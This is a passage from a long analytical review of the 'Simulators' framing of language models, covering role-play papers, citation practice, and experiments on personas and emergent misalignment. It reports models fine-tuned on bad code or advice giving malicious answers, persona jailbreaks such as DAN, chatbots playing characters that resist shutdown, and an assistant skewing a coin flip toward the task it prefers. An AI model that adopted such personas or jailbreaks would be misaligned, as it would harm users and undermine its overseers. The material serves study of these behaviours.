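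Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, worries about prompts with no correct continuation. If a prompt describes an expensive experiment that nobody has run, a perfect predictor of internet text may well give the result that someone would have invented for a web page, not the result the experiment would have had. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) makes a related point with reviews of films that don't exist. Truthful critics should say they haven't heard of the film, but the model writes the review. The mixture formula can handle this if s stands for a whole document rather than just a person, because critics rarely publish reviews of films they haven't seen. But the model is then described as a "predictor of documents" instead of a "simulator of characters", which is roughly what Barnes prefers.

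Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, first argues that a model usually spreads its probability over many possible authors and newspapers, so it isn't running a single simulation of anyone. janus's defenders agreed, and the formula already includes this. Greenblatt's second point is more damaging because it shows that a model can predict well and still generate badly. Greenblatt imagines adding a token that never occurs in real text and giving it a probability of 1% at every step. This raises the average penalty by only about 0.01, but a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain the added token with probability 0.99996. After that, the model could do anything without further affecting its training score.

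Only a perfect predictor is sure to generate text like its training data, and no real model is perfect. Greenblatt suspected, though not confidently, that the repetitive loops in long generated texts were an example of text diverging from the training data for this reason. So a low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a simulated character will stay in character for a long conversation, and researchers have to measure that separately.

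### After post-training

In *Simulators*, janus left the effects of post-training for later work. Those effects depend on the kind of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss and changes only the training text, so a fine-tuned model such as text-davinci-002 is still a simulator by janus's definition, though it simulates a much narrower range of text.

RLHF replaces the penalty with a reward. In the comments, janus pointed to a result that connects the two. If the weight β on staying close to the original model is 1, the best possible policy is the original model updated by Bayes' rule on a piece of evidence, where the reward measures how strongly each response fits that evidence. Suppose a model answers as the expert half the time and as the bluffer half the time, and the reward is the logarithm of the raters' approval rate, which is 95% for the expert and 40% for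 the bluffer. With β at 1, training raises the expert's share to 70%, as one correct answer did. With β at 0.1, the share rises to 99.98%, as if the model had seen the same evidence ten times.

Companies used much smaller weights than that. janus gave Anthropic's figure as 0.001, equivalent to counting the evidence a thousand times, and added that developers stop training long before it reaches the optimum. The result may still be a mixture of characters, but the weight on each character no longer describes how likely that character is to have written the text. A commenter under Greenblatt's post argued that the essay's case against calling a language model an oracle therefore doesn't apply to ChatGPT, whose probabilities are closer to a measure of how good an answer is.

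Alexander offers another description, in which a model after RLHF is a simulator successfully simulating an agent that may have dangerous goals. Barnes suspects that the distinction between simulator and agent could disappear, because training might build a simulated agent into the model itself, perhaps by accident. The question was still open in July 2025, when *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) ended a series of posts that compared tools, agents and simulators as ways of thinking about language models.

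These descriptions lead to different predictions. If the assistant is one character among many, a suitable prompt or a little extra training should bring out others, and those characters should have combinations of traits found in human writing. If post-training has turned the network into a single agent, the other characters should be hard to recover, or the agent should only imitate them. *Simulators* contains no experiment that tests these predictions, so a paper that applies its claim to a modern assistant needs other evidence.

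## How papers on role play cite "Simulators"

In May 2023, eight months after janus posted the essay, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed role play as a way of talking about chatbots. The three researchers worked at DeepMind, Imperial College London and EleutherAI, and *Nature* published their paper that November. They note that people find it natural to say that a chatbot "knows" or "wants" something, and that prose without such words soon becomes clumsy. Taken literally, though, the words make a text predictor sound far more human than it is, so they propose applying them to the character that the chatbot plays.

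The character comes from a hidden opening text, which describes a helpful assistant and usually adds some sample conversation. As with Nardo's Alice, a base model continues this script with what the character would probably say. The user's messages become part of the script and can soon outweigh the short description at the top. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain Bing Chat's strange conversations. The love triangle is a familiar plot, so a conversation that starts to resemble one can lead the model to play the rejected lover. The model can likewise play a machine that attacks people to save itself, because science fiction has many such characters.

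### The two citations of janus

The paper offers two metaphors. In the simpler one, a chatbot plays a single character. In the other, it is "a superposition of simulacra within a multiverse of possible characters". The preprint first cites janus where it introduces this second metaphor, near the end of the introduction. It cites janus a second time in the fourth section, after describing a simulator "capable of stochastically generating an infinity of simulacra".

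Both are framing citations. The authors write that one "can see" a chatbot or "can think of" a model in these terms, and they advise readers to switch between metaphors as needed. The citations tell readers where the idea came from, but no factual claim in the paper depends on them.

The paper adds the second metaphor because the first is slightly misleading. An actor usually studies a part beforehand, whereas a language model has only the script so far, so Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a performer in improvised theatre. "Superposition" is a term from quantum physics, but here it means a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation. This distribution corresponds to the weights in the mixture formula. Each new line of dialogue makes some characters less likely. The paper cites Reynolds and McDonell's own work from 2021 for the "multiverse", the tree of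 ways a text could continue.

Shanahan and colleagues also make a small change to the definition of a simulator. They use the term for the base model together with the sampling procedure and a suitable user interface, whereas janus uses it for the trained model. Under the new definition, changing the temperature changes the simulator even though the network stays the same.

### The game of 20 questions

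Shanahan and colleagues explain superposition with the game of 20 questions, in a section that doesn't cite janus. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot, they argue, never chooses one and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. After each answer, fewer objects remain possible.

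They also propose a test. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. The user then regenerates that reply. If the chatbot had settled on an object at the start, it should name the same one again, but they expect it to sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

The reasoning behind the test is sound. The network receives the same transcript both times, and only the random draw differs. If two draws produce different objects, the transcript did not determine the object. But the paper gives no transcripts or counts, so this is a prediction about chatbots, not an experimental result.

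A repeated answer is harder to interpret. Suppose four objects still fit, and the model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Two draws will name different objects 70% of the time. If the model instead gives one object 97% and the others 1% each, two draws will differ only about 6% of the time, even though the model still hasn't chosen an object in advance. Post-training can narrow a model's outputs in this way, so a user who sees the same object five times can't conclude that the chatbot chose it in advance.

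According to a footnote in the paper, a chatbot could easily be made to commit to an object, for example by writing it down in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Many current assistants write hidden reasoning before they reply. If the software keeps that text from one turn to the next, the assistant can play the game as a person would, and the example no longer fits it.

Shanahan and colleagues then apply regeneration to false statements, which they divide into three kinds. A chatbot that makes things up should give answers with quite different meanings when the user regenerates the reply. One that plays an honest character but has outdated information should keep giving the same wrong answer. In their example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup would keep naming France as champions. A chatbot that plays a deceiver may also repeat itself within one conversation,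 but its story should change with the listener. A dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can compare the answers and expose the lie.

This proposal is useful, and it doesn't rely on the essay as evidence. However, it has the same weakness as the game. A model whose outputs vary little may invent a fact and repeat it every time, which would look like an honest mistake.

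The paper also applies superposition to self-preservation. If a chatbot plays a character that fears being shut down, it is unclear whether the character would try to save, for example, certain computers, all the running copies of the chatbot, or just the copy in this conversation. Several such ideas of the self may fit the conversation at first, and the character's own statements then rule some out.

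### What the authors decline to claim

At the end of the section on the game, Shanahan and colleagues say that they don't mean to imply that a chatbot contains explicit representations of simulacra. They leave that question open because they want a vocabulary for describing behaviour. The regeneration test suits this purpose, since it can show that a chatbot has not committed to an object, but not what the network contains instead.

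The paper is about base models, and it calls the effect of reinforcement learning on its metaphor "unclear", adding that the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down". It still recommends the language of role play for assistants trained with RLHF. It cites earlier experiments in which some forms of RLHF made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, and argues that taking such statements literally is no less problematic after this training than before it. This is a reason to word descriptions carefully, but it doesn't show that an assistant is still a mixture of characters, even though the paper's example of a chatbot playing 20 questions is ChatGPT.

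"Role play with large language models" says that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own, and that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". This is a stronger claim than janus made in "Simulators", which left open whether a trained network might pick up aims of its own. The paper cites nothing for the stronger claim, and the regeneration test can't support it, because a network could vary its characters freely and still have some tendency common to all of them.

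The paper warns that a chatbot able to send email or use a bank account can cause real losses while playing a part, and that the victim would take little comfort from knowing it was only a role.

### Credit for an idea and credit for evidence

*Nature* printed short notes under some of the paper's references to explain why those works matter. The note on "Simulators" credits the essay with introducing an idea, and the note on Andreas's "Language Models as Agent Models" credits that paper with presenting preliminary evidence. The May preprint did not cite Andreas's paper, which includes experiments. The November version added that citation and still credited the essay with the idea.

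The paper took more from janus than its two citations and a note suggest. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work, Shanahan writes that the role-play angle "draws heavily on a long blogpost", and names "Simulators" and its author. He then lists ideas that this angle yields, including the simulator with its many simulacra, the superposition and the branching multiverse, which are most of the concepts in the second half of the paper. A framing citation can therefore mean that a paper took many of its ideas from an essay, even where it took no evidence from it.

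Shanahan and colleagues also cite Cleo Nardo, but for another LessWrong post from March 2023 rather than "The Waluigi Effect". In that post, Nardo advises people who want to predict GPT-4 to learn about the world instead of about transformers, the type of network behind such models. The citation is in the third section, after a statement that the roles a chatbot takes on depend largely on the characters in its training text, from novels and screenplays to newspaper articles. This is a factual claim with no other source, so the deletion test classes the citation as evidence, though the claim is plausible enough that few readers would ask for a source. Anyone who searched for papers citing Nardo could easily count this one as a paper on the Waluigi effect, especially as it discusses Bing Chat's hostile conversations, which Nardo had used in the Waluigi essay. But Shanahan and colleagues explain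 those conversations by familiar plots and don't mention the idea of a good character summoning its opposite.

### How later papers pass on the credit

Once the idea was in *Nature*, researchers could cite the paper there without mentioning the essay. Some of the first to cite it for role play were researchers who had written it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) discusses two long conversations about consciousness and religion between Shanahan and Claude 3 Opus, an assistant from Anthropic. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models* (Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues, 2024), by a team in Avignon, uses role play to make chatbots better at conversation in French. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses the philosophical question of whether a chatbot's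 character has a mind. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with assistants as stand-ins for human users.

The four uses of a citation apply to the role-play paper just as they do to the essays:

| Citing paper | Where | Citing words or context | Work credited | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan and Singler | Background on language models | "in terms of role play" | Role-play paper | Framing |
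| Njifenjou and colleagues | Method | "the simulacra and simulator framing" | Role-play paper | Framing |
| Keeling and Street | Introduction | "simulated or role-played by LLMs" | Role-play paper | Framing |
| Keeling and Street | Open questions | "capable of simulating a multiplicity of characters" | Role-play paper | Evidence |
| Kang and colleagues | Introduction and related work | Groups of references on persona prompting | Role-play paper | List |
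| Kang and colleagues | Definition of their models | "Following Andreas" | Andreas | Evidence |

"Simulators" is missing from the reference lists of the Avignon paper and both papers from 2026. That is no fault if their authors learned the idea from *Nature*, but a count of citations to the essay would miss some of its influence. A reader who wants to know where the idea came from also has to go through the role-play paper first.

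Njifenjou and colleagues cite the framing of Shanahan and colleagues but drop some of its caution. Shanahan and colleagues had expressly declined to say that simulacra were represented in the model. Njifenjou and colleagues write that a language model has "swallowed" countless simulacra during its training and that all possible simulacra "already exist in the simulator". They add no evidence for this claim about what a model contains.

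Their experiments don't depend on that statement. They gave Vicuna, a model fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, a structured prompt containing instructions, a personality and the conversation so far. People then chatted with it in French, and evaluators rated 72 of the conversations from 1 to 5. With the full role-play prompt, Vicuna scored 3.88 for coherence and 3.40 for seeming human. BlenderBot, a chatbot fine-tuned for conversation, scored 2.95 and 3.00, but it still scored slightly higher than Vicuna for keeping the conversation going, at 3.85 to 3.72. These scores show that the prompt was useful, whether or not the model contains simulacra.

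Another of the team's results is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the framing. If all the characters already exist in a model after its initial training, the right prompt should bring out a good conversationalist in a base model too. But when evaluators compared conversations that the models had held with themselves, the base model LLaMA-13B came last with the full role-play prompt. It scored 891 on the Elo scale used in chess, against 1,041 for the Vicuna model of the same size, which implies that Vicuna would win about 70% of comparisons between the two. The comparison isn't quite fair to the base model, because the prompt consisted largely of instructions, which only Vicuna had learned to follow. Vicuna had trouble staying in character, though, and the team had to filter out replies in which it called itself an assistant.

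Keeling and Street adopt the vocabulary but reach a different conclusion from Shanahan and colleagues, who write in the role-play paper that there is "no-one at home" in a chatbot. Keeling and Street argue that the chatbot's character may well have beliefs and desires, though they leave open whether it is conscious. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that something has a mind if attributing mental states to it is the best way to predict what it does. Wilson, the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in the film *Cast Away*, fails this test because physics predicts everything a ball does. They argue that a chatbot's character passes because its replies surprise and correct the user, and because two users could independently arrive at the same view of it.

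The argument works only if the underlying model has no mind, so it depends on the question that janus left open. Keeling and Street admit that a queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons has no mind of her own, because the mind of the person playing her already explains everything she does. If a language model had beliefs and aims of its own, its characters would be in the same position as the queen. Keeling and Street answer janus's question partly with early experimental evidence from other researchers and partly by pointing out that several models may contribute to one conversation. They don't cite the role-play paper for this step.

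Keeling and Street do cite the paper by Shanahan and colleagues, towards the end, for the claim that language models can simulate many characters with distinct psychological profiles. Shanahan and colleagues had offered this as a way of thinking and had run no experiments, so Keeling and Street are treating a suggestion as evidence. This does little harm, because anyone with a chatbot can check the claim in a few minutes. Keeling and Street also cite a different LessWrong post, about a popular image of language models as monsters in masks, so they had no general objection to citing the forum.

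Similar ideas don't prove influence either. Keeling and Street compare a character to a glider in the Game of Life, as janus did, but they do so while discussing Dennett. Kang and colleagues treat the probability of an utterance as a mixture over the states of possible speakers, including their emotions, beliefs and goals. This is the mixture formula applied to whole utterances instead of single tokens, and a statistician could have written it without reading "Simulators". Kang and colleagues cite Andreas for the claim that base models represent such speakers internally. Andreas had at least tested the idea in a small network.

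Kang and colleagues cite the role-play paper itself less accurately. They list it among the references for their statement that most work on simulating people prompts instruction-tuned chat models with descriptions of personas, a practice they then criticise. But Shanahan and colleagues had said that they focused on the base model, which is the kind of model Kang and colleagues recommend.

Their experiments bear on the question that Shanahan and colleagues called unclear. They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. On three of these, they compared each model's lines with human-written ones using MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. In one planning task, the simulated user had a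 private list of wishes for a day out. When the other speaker asked how they were, the replies from the human and the base model were that they were fine, whereas the instruction-tuned model's reply went straight to a request for places with outdoor seating. These results suggest that post-training makes a model worse at reproducing the mix of ordinary speakers. They don't settle whether the assistant is still one character among others, because the experiments measured only how well the models imitated users.

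### Shanahan's later papers

Shanahan has been more careful with the framing than some who borrowed it. He and Singler studied conversations with Claude from March 2024, the longer of which ran to 43,000 words. Claude had been through extensive post-training, so the uncertainty from the role-play paper applied to it. Shanahan and Singler call role play "one way to think" of such systems, and say they don't need a firm view to study the language and its cultural sources.

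The same paper discusses janus at some length as a person to be studied. Shanahan had written on X that janus and others, in their work with Claude, were exploring the behaviour of "an exotic mind-like artefact", testing philosophical concepts, making a kind of performance art and having fun, with no clear boundaries between these. janus replied that he was right on all counts. The passage fits none of the four uses because it concerns janus's later experiments, not the argument of "Simulators".

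Another paper from 2024, "Simulacra as Conscious Exotica", uses the essay's term in its title. Shanahan describes it as an attempt to reconcile role play with his earlier, Wittgenstein-influenced work on consciousness. It asks whether imitation might at some point become the real thing. This is a considerable shift from 2023, when Shanahan used the idea of role play mainly to warn against taking a chatbot's words at face value.

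### A formal definition of simulation

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025), a short mathematical note, credits both janus and Shanahan. Its abstract says that the theory makes precise the idea that language models role-play, and cites Shanahan's "Simulacra as Conscious Exotica". The first section lists seven assumptions, the sixth of which is that people may usefully view language models as simulators. Simmons remarks that many have argued this by now, and adds, "I first encountered the idea in janus (2022)."

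In this theory, a simulation always involves an observer. The observer has a model of the thing to be simulated, ways of describing it in a prompt, and a rule for reading the language model's output. The simulation succeeds if

M_O(Pr_O) = τ_O(M_L(Pr_L)).

The left side gives the probabilities of the outcomes the observer expects. On the right, M_L(Pr_L) gives the probabilities of the language model's outputs for the prompts this observer uses, and τ_O translates the outputs into outcomes. For an approximate simulation, the two sides only have to be within a chosen distance of each other.

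Simmons's example is a fair coin. The observer uses the prompts "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin" equally often, and reads "Heads" and "Tails" as the two results. A model that gives each word a probability of 50% succeeds, and there are three ways to fail:

- The sampling may be wrong. A model that gives "Heads" 51% is nearly fair, but a program that always picks the most likely word will produce nothing but heads. Simmons measured a distance of 0.5 from the fair coin in this case, and of about 0.01 when the program sampled at random.
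- The model's probabilities may be wrong, as when it gives "Heads" 90%.
- The observer may not understand the output. A model that answers "H" or "T" with equal probability fails for an observer who is looking only for the full words, and succeeds for one who accepts the letters.

The first failure supports Shanahan and colleagues' decision to count the sampling procedure as part of the simulator. The third makes simulation depend on the observer. Many sets of characters can produce the same predictions, but Simmons doesn't need to find the right set, because the observer states in advance what the model should simulate. As a result, the theory can't be used to discover a character that nobody has thought to look for.

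The coin example also tests only part of the theory. Suppose a model always answers "Heads" to "flip a coin" and "Tails" to "toss a coin", and gives each answer half the time to "simulate a coin". Averaged over the three prompts, heads comes up half the time, so the equation holds, although few people would say that this model simulates a fair coin. A fuller test would also check that the model's answers change when the observer intervenes, for instance by placing the coin heads up. The theory allows for such interventions, but Simmons leaves them out of the example for brevity.

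The note's citation of "Simulators" is best classified as framing, since it shows where Simmons met the idea but supports no step of the argument. It comes close to being a test citation because the note formalises simulation, but Simmons uses a different definition from janus. Janus calls a model a simulator because of how developers trained it, whatever it is asked to imitate, while under Simmons's definition the same model can simulate a coin for one observer and fail to do so for another. The mathematics comes from earlier work on causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. For the words "simulator" and "simulacra", Simmons refers to the philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who had used them with somewhat similar meanings.

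## How experiments on personas use the simulator idea

If a chatbot's assistant is one character among many, a little extra training should be enough to bring out another. Betley, Tan and colleagues got a result very much like this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), although they hadn't set out to test *Simulators*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that models trained this way praised the Nazis. When the researchers told a model they'd had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

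Betley and colleagues don't cite janus, but the mixture formula suggests an explanation for their result. Suppose a model assigns a weight of 99.9% to a careful adviser and 0.1% to a malicious one. The careful adviser gives a certain kind of bad answer 0.1% of the time, and the malicious one gives it 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the malicious adviser's weight rises to 33% after one such answer and above 99% after two. A malicious adviser would also give bad advice about marriage and money, so training on bad code could worsen the model's answers to every other kind of question.

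### Bad advice in other fields

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how general the effect was and what caused it. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any single field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. Misaligned here means that the model showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

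Training on subtly wrong answers made models slightly more misaligned than training on obviously wrong ones. This would make sense if the model were inferring a character, since cartoonishly bad advice could come from someone joking. But the grading may account for part of the difference, because the graders put absurd answers in a separate category that didn't count as misaligned.

The team also used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This training also produced broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example of bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model already represented. Before the training, the model's written reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes mentioned a "bad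 boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak.

### A feature for a toxic character

The team looked for that representation with a *sparse autoencoder*. At each token, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. The team's dictionary had 2.1 million directions, or *features*, of which only 64 could be active at each token. Researchers try to identify what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

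The search had several stages. The team compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. They then steered GPT-4o with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token:

h′ = h + αd.

Here h is the original internal state, d is the direction and α is the strength. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they chose the largest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They then focused on the ten strongest features.

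The most powerful feature, named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm or fiction.

The persona explanation also requires that an evil character make the bad training answers easier to predict. Wang and colleagues tested this by steering the model with the toxic feature before any fine-tuning and measuring its average penalty on the training sets. The penalty fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. This result fits the simulator idea, and it is the closest the study comes to testing whether bad answers lead the model to a bad character.

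Another test used 15,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet and 15,000 ordinary instructions. A language model judged which of the jailbreaks asked the chatbot to adopt a persona. The team then scored each prompt by the toxic feature's peak activity. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a random ordinary instruction (an AUROC of 0.96) and a 93% chance of scoring higher than a random jailbreak without a persona (an AUROC of 0.93). An uninformative score would give 50% (an AUROC of 0.5).

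Those figures are high, but the judge checked only for personas that were "atypical and transgressive". The comparison had no set of harmless characters, such as a cheerful pirate. So the feature could represent an evil character, as the team believes, or a nasty way of speaking that evil characters share. Longer prompts may also produce higher peak activity, because they give the feature more chances to reach a high value, and a detailed persona description is likely to be longer than an ordinary instruction.

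Other results make it unlikely that fine-tuning just replaces the model's usual persona with a single villainous one. Steering with the toxic feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which other features could cause. Each fine-tuned model had its own pattern of misbehaviour, and none matched the pattern from any single feature. Some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data also gave a few misaligned answers, mostly when they had become incoherent. The toxic feature was barely active in those models.

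It was still a good warning sign. Among models trained on the synthetic code and advice, it perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, its activity rose with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues write that the feature represents "a simulated character with consistent traits" and that a model may learn many personas before post-training. They cite nothing by janus, Nardo or Shanahan, although they cite six posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, including one for a method they use. A search for citations of *Simulators* would therefore miss this paper, which contains some of the best evidence for the simulator idea.

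The paper instead connects its findings to *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), in which Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed a persona explanation of false statements. Models sometimes give wrong answers even when their internal states suggest that they have the right one. According to the persona hypothesis, this happens because the model has inferred a speaker who would get the answer wrong. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Joshi's team found that fine-tuning on one set of facts could make a model more truthful about unrelated facts. This effect is the reverse of emergent misalignment and was reported more than a year earlier.

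### Trait vectors and the Assistant Axis

A sparse autoencoder produces millions of features, and someone then has to find out what they mean. Chen and colleagues (2025) started with the meaning. Given a description of a trait in ordinary words, their method collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the resulting *persona vector* as the difference between the two averages:

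v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | no trait).

Adding v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, stress that the same vectors respond to a system prompt, to examples in the conversation and to fine-tuning. In the mixture formula, a prompt is evidence about who is writing. Fine-tuning may play a similar role if it moves the model along the same directions.

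A trait is only part of a character, however. The vector for evil breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are closer to a list of bad behaviors than to a whole character. Later work described in the textbook made ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once. Researchers can therefore build something like a character out of traits, but this doesn't show whether the model stores its characters that way.

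In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues report that a model's default persona is linked to a single direction in its activations. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes this direction as the main way personas differ inside instruction-tuned models. The assistant is at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. Steering a model away from that extreme appears to make it lose track of the fact that it is an AI, and some conversations, such as emotional ones, move it the same way without steering.

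The same axis exists in the base models, where it seems to represent assistant-like human characters. This suggests that post-training builds the assistant partly from what the base model already represents. The finding is also consistent with Bing Chat's long, strange conversations, although nobody has published measurements of that model's internal states.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, describe a *persona selection model*. In this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters before post-training, which then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They capitalize the name to distinguish this character from the network that generates it, much as janus distinguishes a simulacrum from its simulator.

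They credit janus twice. A sentence beginning "We claim no originality" cites *Simulators* along with five other sources, including Andreas and the *Nature* paper on role play. A later sentence cites Andreas and janus for the concept of "an agent model or persona". Both citations serve to frame the argument, since their evidence comes from other people's experiments and from Claude's behaviour.

The model comes with a rule for predicting the effects of training. Given a prompt and the response that developers reward, one asks what sort of character would respond that way, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. Marks and colleagues apply this to several surprising results:

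- *Old bird names.* Models that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.
- *Inoculation prompting.* When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, a model trained on the same code doesn't become broadly misaligned.
- *Descriptions without examples.* A model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German did respond in German when told to be Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of this.
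- *Stories about AI.* When researchers added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the original training text, the finished assistant behaved worse. Descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect.

Inoculation prompting is good evidence for explanations that involve characters, because it keeps the code the same and changes only what the code implies about its writer. Someone who writes insecure code on request is following instructions, while someone who adds it unasked probably has bad intentions. But the model may simply have learned to write insecure code only when asked, which would also explain the result. The experiment with stories about AI is harder to explain without characters, because it changes which characters are available to the model before post-training begins.

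Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence for the persona selection model than a successful forecast would be. Insecure code could come from a malicious programmer, a careless one or a joker, and the persona selection model doesn't predict which of these personas a fine-tuned model will adopt. It could also have explained the result if the fine-tuned model had only become careless. The actual result surprised Betley and colleagues, who reported it more than two years after *Simulators* appeared online. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, which reports experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, offers no general theory of which narrow lessons will generalize broadly and says that one may be difficult to give.

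Some behaviour doesn't look like a character's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and did it badly, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute with behaviour if it can treat every unlifelike answer as a poor portrayal. Marks and colleagues do say it would count against the theory if text in the Assistant's lines served a purpose other than portraying the Assistant, like digits in a novel's dialogue that carry a coded message from the author.

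A stricter version of the theory treats fine-tuning as Bayes' rule applied to training examples. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, and a result from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also suggests this. They took GPT-4o after training on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on good examples, four at a time. Within 35 steps (140 examples), secure code had cut the misalignment score to about 0.1%, and good health advice had cut it to 0.5%. In the example of the two advisers, a good answer is only about twice as likely to come from the careful one, so under Bayes' rule 140 good answers could never outweigh thousands of bad ones. Fine-tuning may shift weight between characters, but not by the amount Bayes' rule predicts.

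### What post-training adds

Experiments on features and vectors support the claim that models contain reusable, character-like representations. Researchers have found these representations, linked them to text the model was trained on before post-training, and changed the model's behaviour by altering them. The claim that an assistant is *only* a simulator goes further, because it rules out aims or habits that belong to no character.

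Wang and colleagues' method couldn't have tested that, because they trained their autoencoder on the base model's activations and so could only find features that existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues raise a related worry, that features from before post-training may simply be easier for researchers to interpret. Other studies have found features that exist only in post-trained models, for refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. In one study, such features made up less than 1% of the total, but even a few could matter a great deal.

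Marks and colleagues also had models complete a message from a user who flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means a simple probability problem, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal odds.

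A neutral predictor would not favor the coin flip outcome that the Assistant prefers, especially while writing the user's words, so Sonnet 4.5 isn't a pure predictor of human text. The result doesn't show what it is instead. The network may have acquired its own preferences, the Assistant's preferences may affect how it writes other characters, or it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like.

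Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities, from a network that is like an operating system, which runs characters and has no goals, to an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, post-training might build a simple mechanism for choosing characters, and they give an example of how that could go wrong. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the user is deceived although neither character has lied, so a study of the characters' honesty would find nothing wrong.

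In *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, Anthropic says it is confident that the model describes an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that the description is complete.

On a rival reading, post-training creates a persona of its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* starts from what it calls the "simulator picture", citing janus, Shanahan and colleagues, and Andreas, but objects that a model's characters do not all have the same status. Post-trained models can recognise when they are producing the text themselves, and some can later pick out their own writing, while base models can do neither. The paper interprets this as recognition of the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes.

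Kang and colleagues also compared how well base and instruction-tuned models predict human remarks and their own. A good predictor of human conversation should assign about the same probability to both. The base models came close to this, but the instruction-tuned versions assigned high probability to their own remarks and much lower probability to human ones. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation, so that an instruction-tuned model is no longer simply a mixture of human speakers.

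The two readings are largely compatible. The Assistant Axis in base models suggests that post-training starts with characters the model already has. The coin flips and the post-trained model's recognition of its own text suggest that it can do things no character in the base model did. Papers can now cite experiments for the first point, but the coin flips count against the strict view that a post-trained assistant is only a simulator.

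### Whether persona effects carry over

Researchers who use models to imitate survey respondents want to know whether a persona that changes a model's answers in one setting will change them in the same way in other settings.

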